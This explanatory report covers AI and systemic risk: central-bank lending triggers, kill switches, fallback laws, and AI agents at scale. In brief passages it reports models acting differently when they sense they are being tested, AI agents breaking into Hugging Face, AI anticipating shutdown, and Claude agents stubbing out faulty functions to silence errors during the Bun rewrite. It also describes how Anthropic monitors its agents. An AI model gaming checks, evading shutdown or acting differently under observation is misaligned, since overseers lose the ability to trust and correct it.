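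International rules require large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025) suggest that this buffer may offer less protection once AI manages banks' cash. Withdrawals could be larger than the rule assumes, and a bank would have little time to sell the assets without driving down their price.

### Lending without a meeting

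Their main proposal is a lending facility that opens automatically. The central bank would announce that when a particular market indicator reached a set level, banks, and perhaps large non-bank investors, could immediately borrow cash or securities. Borrowers would hand over collateral, and the central bank would lend less than it was worth, for example $90 against a $100 bond. This reduction is called a *haircut*. The software could be a simple rule written by people, with no machine learning.

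The announcement might prevent some crises by itself. In an earlier column, *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) explain that if firms know the central bank will step in after prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to adopt strategies that profit only if prices fall further. They compare this to short-term interest rates. When a central bank announces a rate, the market usually moves to it with little action from the bank, because traders know the bank could enforce it.

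Under the proposal, officials would exercise their judgement when writing the rules, before any crisis, instead of during one. They would have to choose which indicator to use, what level triggers lending, who may borrow, what collateral borrowers must provide, and when the lending stops. This is limiting in advance, much as engineers decide beforehand which districts will lose power when a grid's frequency falls. The officials would have months to debate and test the rules, but they would be deciding how to handle a crisis they had not yet seen.

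Danielsson and Uthemann think that requiring a person to approve the lending during a crisis could make the crisis worse. In the numerical example, every bank would run if the approval step reduced the chance of timely lending from 90 to 50 per cent. The requirement might therefore cause a crisis even if the person approved every loan.

But an automatic rule will sometimes act when nothing serious is wrong. Danielsson estimates that a crisis occurs once every 43 years, or about every 10,750 trading days. If a trigger gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, it would open the facility wrongly about 11 times for every real crisis. That may be acceptable if banks borrow against good collateral and repay the money, but much less so if they come to depend on the loans.

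### Linking the machines

With a trigger, the central bank knows when to lend but not how firms will respond. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose direct links between the authorities' AI and the AI that firms use. The central bank could use its AI to send a hypothetical event to each firm's AI, ask how it would react, and combine the answers without seeing the data behind them.

Suppose a central bank asks what each firm would do if bond prices fell by 4 per cent. The firms' combined sales would lower prices further, so the bank asks again at each new price until the answers stop changing. If every fall of 1 per cent causes sales that lower prices by another 0.5 per cent, the total fall is 4/(1 − 0.5), or 8 per cent. If the extra fall is 0.9 per cent, the total is 40 per cent, and at 1 per cent the selling never stops in this simple calculation. A central bank that discovered this feedback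 loop while markets were calm could change its rules or warn the firms.

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a more ambitious facility. The central bank's own AI would watch for growing weaknesses, test possible responses through the links during a crisis, and carry out the best one. It might act alone or under a person's supervision. They estimate that a capable system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so most authorities probably couldn't build one themselves. They suggest hiring private firms in the authority's own country.

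Several authorities could train a system together by *federated learning*, in which each trains a copy on its own confidential data and shares only the resulting model weights. Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident when they say there is practically no way to work back from the weights to the data. Researchers have recovered training examples from models and from the updates that participants share, though engineers can make this recovery harder.

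The links also depend on firms' systems giving answers that match what they would do in a real crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, describes experiments in which AI models behaved differently when there were signs that they were being monitored or tested. The experiments deliberately encouraged this, so they don't show how common it is. A simpler problem is that a bank could connect a cautious system to the central bank and trade with a different one, so regulators would need to check which system it actually used for trading.

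### Why officials may not be able to switch the AI off

A central bank might avoid much of this by ordering firms to turn off their AI when trouble starts, just as exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. Danielsson argued in December 2025 that this would not work because firms depend on AI to function, so shutting it down could cause more disruption than leaving it running. It may also be unclear which system to stop, because many systems at different institutions interact.

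When an exchange closes for 15 minutes, investors keep their shares and wait, but a bank that switches off the AI system managing its cash still has to pay what it owes that afternoon. Other banks may be counting on those payments to make their own, and they could easily take a missed payment as a sign that the bank is failing. Turning off one bank's AI might therefore start the run that officials wanted to prevent.

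Danielsson gave no example of such a shutdown, and his argument is stronger for some uses of AI than others. A bank could probably suspend an AI trading strategy without much harm. Suspending an AI that manages cash could do more harm, depending on whether the bank has kept older software and people who can run it. Before a crisis, a central bank could require banks to keep both, though this would be expensive for those that had adopted AI to save money.

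Danielsson also warned that AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt. A system could do this without resisting its owners. For example, it could predict a trading halt and sell beforehand, as many Chinese investors did in January 2016.

Breeden said the Bank of England was exploring whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a collapse. These would stop the trading rather than the AI, which avoids part of Danielsson's objection. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, calls both kinds of control "partly an illusion" in a future where AI agents understand people much better than people understand them. He describes that future as a speculative worst case and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its risks. He would keep some markets separate so that people could still run them.

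### Exploiting a known rule

If firms know that help will arrive at a certain point, they may take more risk, which economists call *moral hazard*. They may also try to set off the trigger. A firm that wanted cheap loans could sell bonds when the price was already close to the threshold, then borrow once the facility opened.

Danielsson and Uthemann reply that a well-designed rule can remove the worst outcomes and leave firms with little need to borrow, but they admit that a badly designed one would encourage gaming. The comparison with interest rates also has limits. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs to hold down a short-term rate, but it can't know what a troubled company's bonds are worth.

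The collateral rules show how hard the design could be. Suppose the central bank promises to lend $90 against a bond that normally trades at $100. If the price falls to $80 for good reason, a bank can borrow more than the bond is worth and never repay. If the central bank instead lends 90 per cent of the current price, it takes less risk, but the bank gets only $72 when it most needs cash.

Central banks have traditionally dealt with moral hazard by being deliberately vague about when they will help, a practice called *constructive ambiguity*. Brunnermeier thinks AI may end this. According to American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*, he said that a central bank's speeches, minutes and history are training data, so firms' AI may be able to predict what officials will do. He warned that firms could exploit those predictions in ways nobody would detect,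 even afterwards.

He favours simpler and blunter rules, and argues that only genuine randomness would still stop firms from predicting what the central bank will do. A central bank could, for example, promise to lend after a fall of between 6 and 10 per cent and set the exact point by random draw. Firms would know that help would come by the time the fall reached 10 per cent, so they would still have little reason to bet on a deeper one. But they would find it harder to time their sales to set off the lending. This would keep much of what Danielsson and Uthemann want from a published trigger, though firms would be somewhat uncertain about when the money would arrive.

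### Learning from crises that rarely happen

With one crisis in 43 years, a machine-learning system has very little data to train on. Each crisis is also different, partly because regulators try to prevent the last one from happening again. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) add that the authorities' objectives in a crisis are often unclear and can change. In September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG a day later, with no written goal from which a machine could have derived both decisions.

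Brunnermeier gives an example of how learning from ordinary times can go wrong. Suppose engineers train a trading system on decades of falling interest rates, when long-term bonds rose in value. They want it to earn good returns for the risk it takes, but it may just learn to hold long-term bonds. The two goals look identical in the training data, and the difference appears only when rates rise.

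Danielsson calls this problem *wrong-way risk*. People trust AI because it does well in normal times, and then rely on it in a crisis, when it has the least relevant training. His argument is a strong objection to the central bank AI that he and Uthemann propose, which would have to choose a response to a crisis. The links to firms' systems could supply simulated crises to learn from, but those systems would have no more experience of real crises than the central bank's AI.

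A published lending trigger is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis of the crisis. When prices have fallen far enough, the central bank lends against collateral. The trigger can still start the lending at a bad time or miss trouble in a market that nobody thought to measure.

### Who supervises the supervisor

If people cannot follow the firms' AI, they probably will not be able to follow a central bank's AI that works at the same speed. Bainbridge's objection to asking an operator to check a faster computer would then apply to the central bank's staff. If another machine supervised the central bank's AI, the staff would have the same difficulty checking that machine.

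The official system may not provide an independent view. Danielsson expects most authorities to use the same few models as the firms they supervise, because they can't afford to build better ones. He mentions the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as an exception. If a shared model fails to detect a weakness, both the bank and its supervisor will miss it, and officials may mistake the agreement between the two for confirmation. The X-29 carried analogue backups to guard against this kind of shared error.

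Suppose a bank's AI and a supervisor's AI each miss one dangerous build-up in ten. Both will miss one in 100 if their errors are independent, but if they use the same model, both could miss the same one in ten. The second system would then add cost without catching anything more.

Danielsson and Uthemann have partial answers. Danielsson thinks regulators should stop demanding full explanations of AI decisions, which he considers impossible. The links would let regulators test how a system responds without knowing how it works. *The global financial system in 2026* (Danielsson, 2026) also argues that a more varied set of financial institutions would absorb shocks better, since they would be less likely to sell at the same time. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* puts more emphasis on competition and consumer protection policies, along with changes to financial regulation. More competition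 among suppliers could make firms' models less alike, but not if all the suppliers trained on the same data.

None of this fully answers the objection to letting an official AI choose and carry out its own response. The case for a fixed trigger is stronger because people can read the rule, argue about it and test it in advance. Central banks could also combine the two, along the lines of Sha's Simplex architecture, by letting an AI advise on lending while a simple rule sets limits that the AI can't exceed.

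### What central banks had done by 2026

Danielsson says that central banks still prefer facilities they can activate at their own discretion. They have good reasons, since emergency lending puts public money at risk and officials may learn something during a crisis that no rule anticipated. The Bank of England, for example, began taking applications from British insurers and pension funds for one such facility in January 2025, but it still decides when to activate the facility.

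The Bank's position on AI changed during 2026. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing whether AI agents might all trade in the same direction, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June Breeden went further and said that having a person approve every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) notes that this followed years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient.

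Breeden described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. The experiments simulate markets to find out which features of AI agents make them herd. She also raised the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic services during a disruption. This form of substitution could also matter for emergency lending, because a central bank's money is no use to a bank that cannot make payments.

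Other authorities have focused on different risks or made more general proposals. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called for global rules modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and that 109 banks had undergone stress tests for AI-powered cyberattacks. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund recommended investing in defensive AI "within clear guardrails" and running exercises that include AI across the whole financial system.

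The Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, announced a task force on AI's implications for employment and inflation. Judge (2026), in *The AI Threat to Financial Stability*, points out that the announcement did not mention financial stability. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) notes that American regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on the risks of banks' models.

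## Laws and plans that require a return to human operation

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) began as Senate Bill 212, which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers. But one section covered critical infrastructure controlled by AI, such as power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

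The law that Montana's governor signed on April 16, 2025, requires an AI's operator to write a risk management policy but does not require a return to human operation. The operator may write the policy after putting the AI into service.

### From a shutdown to a policy

The bill as introduced required an operator to be able to return to human control and to consider what a full shutdown of the AI would disrupt. The operator also needed a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and had to test them and review them every year.

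In the second version, the Montana Legislature deleted all of this and instead required the operator's policy to be "reasonable" and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. A plan that the operator had already prepared under federal rules would be enough. The enacted law kept this wording. NIST's framework recommends having a way to deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, so a careful operator may still plan for a shutdown. But the law only requires operators to consider such guidance, sets no deadline and requires no test.

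The second version also covers fewer kinds of AI. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act never defines. It excludes technologies for cybersecurity, firewalls, networking, domain registration and web hosting, among others. These exclusions probably cover Cloudflare's bot scores and much of the automated defence against cyberattacks.

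Every version of the bill applied only to machine learning. The governors that steady a power grid and the software that emptied Amazon's DNS record follow rules that people wrote, so even the original version would not have covered them. An operator could depend completely on ordinary software whose work nobody could do by hand, yet have no duty to plan for losing it.

*Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an article by the legislation tracker MultiState, describes the removal of the shutdown requirement but gives no reason for it. The drafts give none either. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering", and that the result was unfair to business. He was talking about regulation in general, so this is weak evidence of why the legislature changed this section. Cost and doubt about whether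 operators could comply are both plausible reasons, but nobody seems to have put either on record.

### What "human control" could have meant

Suppose a power station in Montana had replaced its turbine governor with a learned controller. If "human control" meant that people must do the controller's work, the station could not have complied, because nobody has ever held a grid's frequency steady by hand. The bill would then have prohibited the learned controller even if the station had kept the old governor in working order, because that excellent fallback is also a machine.

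A more sensible interpretation is that people must regain authority over the facility while ordinary equipment does the fast work. The bill's fallback requirement supports this, because operators had to continue without the AI but did not have to do its work by hand. The old governor would then have been enough. The drawback is that an operator might also have claimed to comply because a manager had the authority to order a shutdown, even if the station had nothing to replace the controller with.

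The bill also did not define a "reasonable" time. An hour might be a reasonable time to call in staff, and it would be soon enough for a city heating network that can tolerate an hour's delay. But in the earlier example of a grid that lost generation, customers would begin to lose power after about 2.7 seconds. A workable rule would compare the time a changeover takes with the time available before serious harm occurs.

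The legislature therefore removed a badly worded duty, but it also removed the sound duty to keep and test a fallback, which a machine-only function could have met.

### What other legislatures copied

Supporters of the right to compute have promoted versions of Montana's law in other states, apparently without the original shutdown duty. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action, a group that promotes model bills to state legislators, urged New Hampshire to become the second state with such a law. The bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

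*Right to Compute Explained*, by State Policy Network, another advocacy group, reports that a pending bill in Ohio follows the same general model as Montana's law. It also says that such laws pair the new right with risk management policies and human oversight requirements. Montana's law requires a risk management policy but not human oversight. Any oversight requirement would have to come from whichever framework the operator consulted.

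After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and other members of Congress introduced an AI "kill switch" bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, possible triggers include an AI that evades a shutdown order, or one that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* gives a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for a company that disobeys an emergency order.

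Such an order would stop the model for everyone who depended on it. The public managed without Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it because people had used it for only three days. A water company that had relied on a model for three years might find a government shutdown as disruptive as a breakdown. Users therefore have more reason to keep a fallback when the government can easily stop the model they use.

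### A stop button in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also gives people a way to stop a high-risk AI system, but does not require them to take over its work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it, for example with a stop button that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

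Article 14's requirement of a safe state suits machine-only functions better than Montana's original wording, because it doesn't assume that anyone ever did the job. But the requirement covers only the state of the AI system itself. A learned controller at a power station could halt exactly as designed while the grid lost the station's output.

Several of the functions described so far cannot be stopped safely. Examples are the control of an unstable aircraft in flight and a bank's cash management on an afternoon when payments are due. Stopping frequency control across a grid causes a blackout, which endangers patients who depend on ventilators at home. In these cases a stop button helps only if it also starts a substitute. Article 15 of the act mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

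The act also covers fewer of these functions than its language suggests. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component.

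Article 14 might not apply to an AI that balanced a grid from second to second, because the grid could not work without the AI. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, described the Commission's guidelines on this category as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status, but the guidelines were still a draft at the time, so the final version could be broader. The act does not apply to military aircraft, and it leaves civil aircraft largely to aviation law.

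Article 14 was due to apply to infrastructure from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force and moved the date to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Article 113 Entry into force and application*.

### "Traditional automation or manual"

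The clearest official wording is in voluntary guidance that the American cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. It recommends that every process using AI have a failsafe that returns it to "traditional automation or manual" operation.

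Under that wording, a power station that reverts from a learned controller to an ordinary governor follows the guidance, and so does a waterworks where staff turn the valves themselves. CISA also advises operators to decide in advance how badly an AI must perform before the plant returns to a system without AI. It recommends that they include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures, and ask suppliers for control over when AI features can be turned off.

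The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors or what they can see and hear. Such checks would work well for a pump that is slowly overheating, but they would have helped less in Granada in April 2025, where the voltage on the transmission grid looked acceptable just before a transformer disconnected.

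The guidance is less convincing on human supervision. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, but they also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person in the loop is little protection against a fault she can't notice in time. The agencies suggest safety thresholds that bring her in earlier, which would help with slow faults, but when a fault is fast, crossing the threshold has to activate another machine.

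They also advise against using large language models for safety decisions in industrial plants. Operators who follow this advice will have less to take back when the AI fails, because simpler equipment will already be doing the most urgent work.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

Guidance of this kind does not establish whether an operator's fallback would work. One proposed test is whether an organisation could run for 72 hours without AI, at short notice and in difficult conditions.

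In a version for a chemical plant, the operators agree beforehand on signs that the AI has become unreliable, such as corrupted sensor data or equipment that starts to oscillate after the AI adjusts it. The person at the console may switch the AI off without waiting for a specialist. Staff then time how long they take to stabilize the plant, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. When they switch the AI back on, it only gives advice at first, while people run the plant and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

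Returning to human operation is a good test for a chemical plant because people ran such plants before AI. In 2022 a learned system from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, but the plant still had conventional controls. Chemical plants typically also have independent safety equipment that shuts a process down within seconds if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Staff can therefore practise without risking an explosion each time they make a mistake.

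The test removes AI but leaves ordinary automation running. Most power grids could probably have passed it in 2026, since their governors and relays do not learn. If the organisers had switched off the governors too, the test would have ended almost immediately. A pass shows that an organisation can operate without its AI, but not that people could do all the work themselves.

Seventy-two hours is also a poor measure for some functions. An unstable aircraft would fail the test within a second. Some organisations might seem to cope on the first day but fail later, as work accumulates. Suppose an AI sorts 2,400 alarms a day at a waterworks, and staff without it can check 1,500. After three days they will have 2,700 unchecked alarms, one of which might be important. They could finish the test only by deciding which alarms to ignore, so the examiners should judge that decision as well as whether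 the pumps are still running.

The Mail & Guardian column that distinguished override from fallback suggests a smaller exercise in which a control room occasionally runs with part of its AI unavailable. Staff learn which decisions become slower, which need extra approval and which operations they must suspend. This exercise is more useful for a machine-only function because suspending part of the work is a valid result, and staff don't have to pretend they can do everything by hand.

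### A reserve of workers

An organisation can hold such exercises only if it still has people who know the work. In November 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a commentary by Carter Price proposing a reserve of critical workers, similar to the National Guard. Governments would pay for training places and encourage experienced workers to stay. Members of the reserve would periodically renew their qualifications and take part in drills, and organisations would write down how the work is done.

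Price's main example is COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. He also describes nuclear scientists who could not reproduce a component last made in the 1980s, because some of the knowledge had never been written down.

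For jobs that people still do, a reserve could be fairly cheap. If a region trained 200 reserve grid dispatchers for ten days a year, the training would take 2,000 working days, equivalent to about nine full-time jobs, and the region would also have to pay for instructors and simulators. A reserve could also give the city heating network from the first section the manual mode it lacked, since the only obstacle was that nobody had trained for the job.

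The proposal goes too far in calling for human-led fallback procedures for any automated critical system. No number of reservists could replace a speed governor, and replacing a large mail filter would take a reserve larger than most armies. Price mentions grid dispatchers, water-treatment operators and emergency clinicians, all of whom do work that people have long done.

His COBOL example supports a different kind of reserve. The retired programmers kept the old machines working rather than calculating unemployment benefits by hand. For a machine-only function, the people worth keeping in reserve are those who can repair the automatic system, install a simpler one, or restart the service after it stops. Ukraine's substation crews and the staff who restarted the Spanish grid did this kind of work. Training a few hundred such people is realistic even when performing the function by hand would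 take millions of people.

### Deciding before the old way disappears

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) put more emphasis on timing in *Load-Bearing*, an agenda from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually in American infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They want operators and governments to act before changes become too expensive or impractical. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

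The argument about timing is strong where an older method still exists. Like Shelby's payments firm, a utility that replaces its software with a learned model can switch back cheaply only while it still maintains the old software.

A machine-only function never had a human version to preserve, so the operator must choose a substitute before the function becomes essential and keep that substitute working afterwards. If no substitute is possible, the decision about whether the benefits justify the dependence should come before anyone builds the system.

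Pendleton and colleagues also point out that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, which itself depends on electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. This could cause serious trouble in a restart. If a grid operator's restoration plan relies on an AI service in a data centre that has lost power, the operator needs the AI to restore the electricity it runs on. Emergency generators can power the data centre for a while, but its telephone and internet connections must also work.

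### A duty that operators could meet

A law for machine-only functions should not require people to take over work that they cannot do. It could instead require the operator of an essential service to do the following before it starts to depend on a machine, whether or not the machine learns:

1. **Safe state.** Describe a condition in which the service can be left without active control, how to reach it, what equipment must still work to get there, and how long the service can stay there without serious harm. If there is no such condition, state this plainly and keep a substitute ready whenever the machine is in use.
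2. **Substitute.** Name the simpler system or the people that will take over, how much of the work they can do, and how quickly they must start. Show that the changeover takes less time than is available before serious harm, and that the fault that stops the machine is unlikely to stop the substitute too.
3. **Tolerated loss of service.** State how much of the service customers may lose, for how long, and who will lose it first. Get a public authority to approve these limits.
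4. **Tested restart.** Restart the service from a complete stop at regular intervals, without the machine and without outside services that might have failed at the same time. Where a full test would do too much harm, test the parts separately and publish what remains untested.

These requirements depend on one another. Suppose a learned controller adjusts a city's water pumps many times a second, which no person could do, to prevent surges that could burst the pipes. If the controller fails, the pumps stop safely and customers draw on a reservoir that holds enough for ten hours of normal demand (all figures are assumed). Simple timers can then run the pumps at a gentler rate that meets 70 per cent of that demand. The reservoir supplies the other 30 per cent, so it lasts about 33 hours.

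If engineers can restore full pumping within 24 hours, nobody loses water. If they need 48 hours, the city must reduce demand by about 9 per cent from the start, or the reservoir will run dry before they finish. An operator that wrote "24 hours" in its plan without testing it might discover on the second day that the work takes longer, when it would be too late for a small reduction. In this example, people decide in advance who will use less water and what the substitute must be able to do, but no one has to control the surges by hand.

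The authority's approval matters because operators have a reason to overstate how long an outage customers will tolerate, which can make almost any fallback look adequate. There are precedents for setting such limits openly. British financial regulators already require banks to state how much disruption to their important services is tolerable, and grid operators plan which districts will lose power first in a shortage.

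The duty would be expensive for small operators, who might share a substitute or a restart team. Sharing works if operators fail one at a time, but not if a faulty update disables them all at once, as CrowdStrike's did to its customers.

Some operators would be unable to name either a safe state or a substitute. If failure was also unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build would apply. An air force may accept the risk for a test pilot who has volunteered and has an ejection seat, but a city's residents have usually not been asked. An operator that can name neither a safe state nor a substitute should therefore have to persuade the authority before connecting them.

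## AI agents working in their thousands

An operator can plan for losing a machine only if someone there knows what the machine does. That is harder to know when thousands of AI agents share the work. An agent is a learned system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

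The number comes from Anthropic itself, like most figures on this subject. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. In the one outside check so far, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding fits the general picture, but it isn't a count of agents, and Anthropic redacted a lot of the report.

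People can do most of these tasks one at a time, such as fixing a bug or running an experiment, but they have never done so many at once. Agents can work around the clock, so if each did only as much in an hour as one person, replacing 30,000 of them would take 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Nobody has measured whether an agent does as much in an hour as a person. Companies would never have paid people to do some of this work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

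Supervising the agents is a machine-only function too. Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August the company analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions by hand would have taken 2.8 million hours that month, the full-time work of about 17,000 people.

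A small team can comfortably review fifty cases a week. But it sees only the cases the machines selected, so it can't easily tell whether they chose the right fifty. Reading a random sample of the rest would at least reveal common mistakes.

### Code that nobody has written or read

Millions of people still write programs themselves, but a particular program may have no human author. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and counts lines of code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines were not written by hand either.

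Other companies are probably well behind. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 per cent of the Python functions it examined from American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of lines that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much people depend on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that AI lets people easily produce large amounts of code with very little value.

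The volume of code still matters to the people who have to read it. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and a second copy of Claude now reads every proposed change. One employee said that on some days everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

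### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. It consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. Memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, can detect many such mistakes before the program runs.

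*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. His account is self-reported, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025.

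Sumner could not follow the work line by line, so he mostly controlled it through rules. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. When something went wrong, such as agents interfering with one another's files or replacing faulty functions with empty ones to get rid of error messages, he changed the instructions rather than correct the code by hand. He accepted the new version only when it passed all of a set of tests, written before the translation began, that made more than a million separate checks.

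Even so, 19 new faults got through, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, Claude left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. In another, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the version that ordinary users received, while the version programmers use for debugging worked correctly.

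Sumner says his team can maintain the new code because it follows the old code so closely. This seems plausible for a translation, since people wrote the original and still understand it, but less so for a program that agents designed themselves. The advantage will shrink at Bun as the team rewrites the code in a style better suited to Rust.

### How long it would take to read

Suppose a company lost its agents and asked ten engineers to read all of Bun's Rust code, which is about 780,000 lines long. Assume that an engineer can read 200 lines an hour carefully enough to notice mistakes, for four hours a day. The job would take 3,900 hours, or 975 working days for one person, so the ten engineers would need about 20 weeks. A company with 20 million lines of such code would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 weeks for 100 engineers.

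Reading the code would take even longer if the agents kept working. If they rewrote 2 per cent of Bun's code every week, the ten engineers would have to use 15,600 of the 40,000 lines they can read in a week to check the changes, and would need 32 weeks to finish. If the agents rewrote more than about 5 per cent a week, the engineers would never finish.

These figures overstate how hard it is to keep a program running, because nobody has to read all of it to repair one fault. If the fault lies somewhere in 5,000 lines, one engineer can read them in 25 hours. But she has to know which 5,000 lines to read, and a team normally knows this from having written the code.

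*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat reassuring experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers. Some added a feature to a small web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the results without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code did about as well as those who inherited code written without AI. But a person had supervised every piece of the AI-assisted code, and the application was small enough for a newcomer to understand in a few hours, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about half a million lines that 64 agents wrote in 11 days.

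People may also learn less when AI does the work in front of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, use a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. This was a short test of one library, so it doesn't establish that programmers lose skills over years, but it suggests that a team which has spent months approving Claude's changes may know its own program less well than you would expect from its members' job titles.

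### If the agents stopped tomorrow

If a company stopped its AI agents, the programs they had already written would keep running. The company would first lose future work, such as new features, experiments and repairs. In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, the median researcher estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. By the researchers' estimate, stopping the agents would cut their output to about a quarter. That would be a serious loss to the company but would not endanger anyone that week.

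Software that nobody repairs eventually becomes unsafe, though. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) names Bun among the programs that use Brotli. When such a flaw appears, somebody has to quickly find where a program uses the faulty part and replace it without breaking anything else. A team that could take 20 weeks to read its code may have only days to do this.

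Other agents, such as the language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts, produce results that people use immediately. If that model stopped, unread alerts would begin to accumulate within minutes, and one of them could be about an intruder. The time people have to respond to a stoppage therefore depends much more on what the agents were doing than on how many there were.

### OpenAI's two pauses

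OpenAI stopped part of its own AI work twice in 2026. The first pause followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The company halted some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, including Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this on August 18 but did not answer questions about when the pause had begun, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

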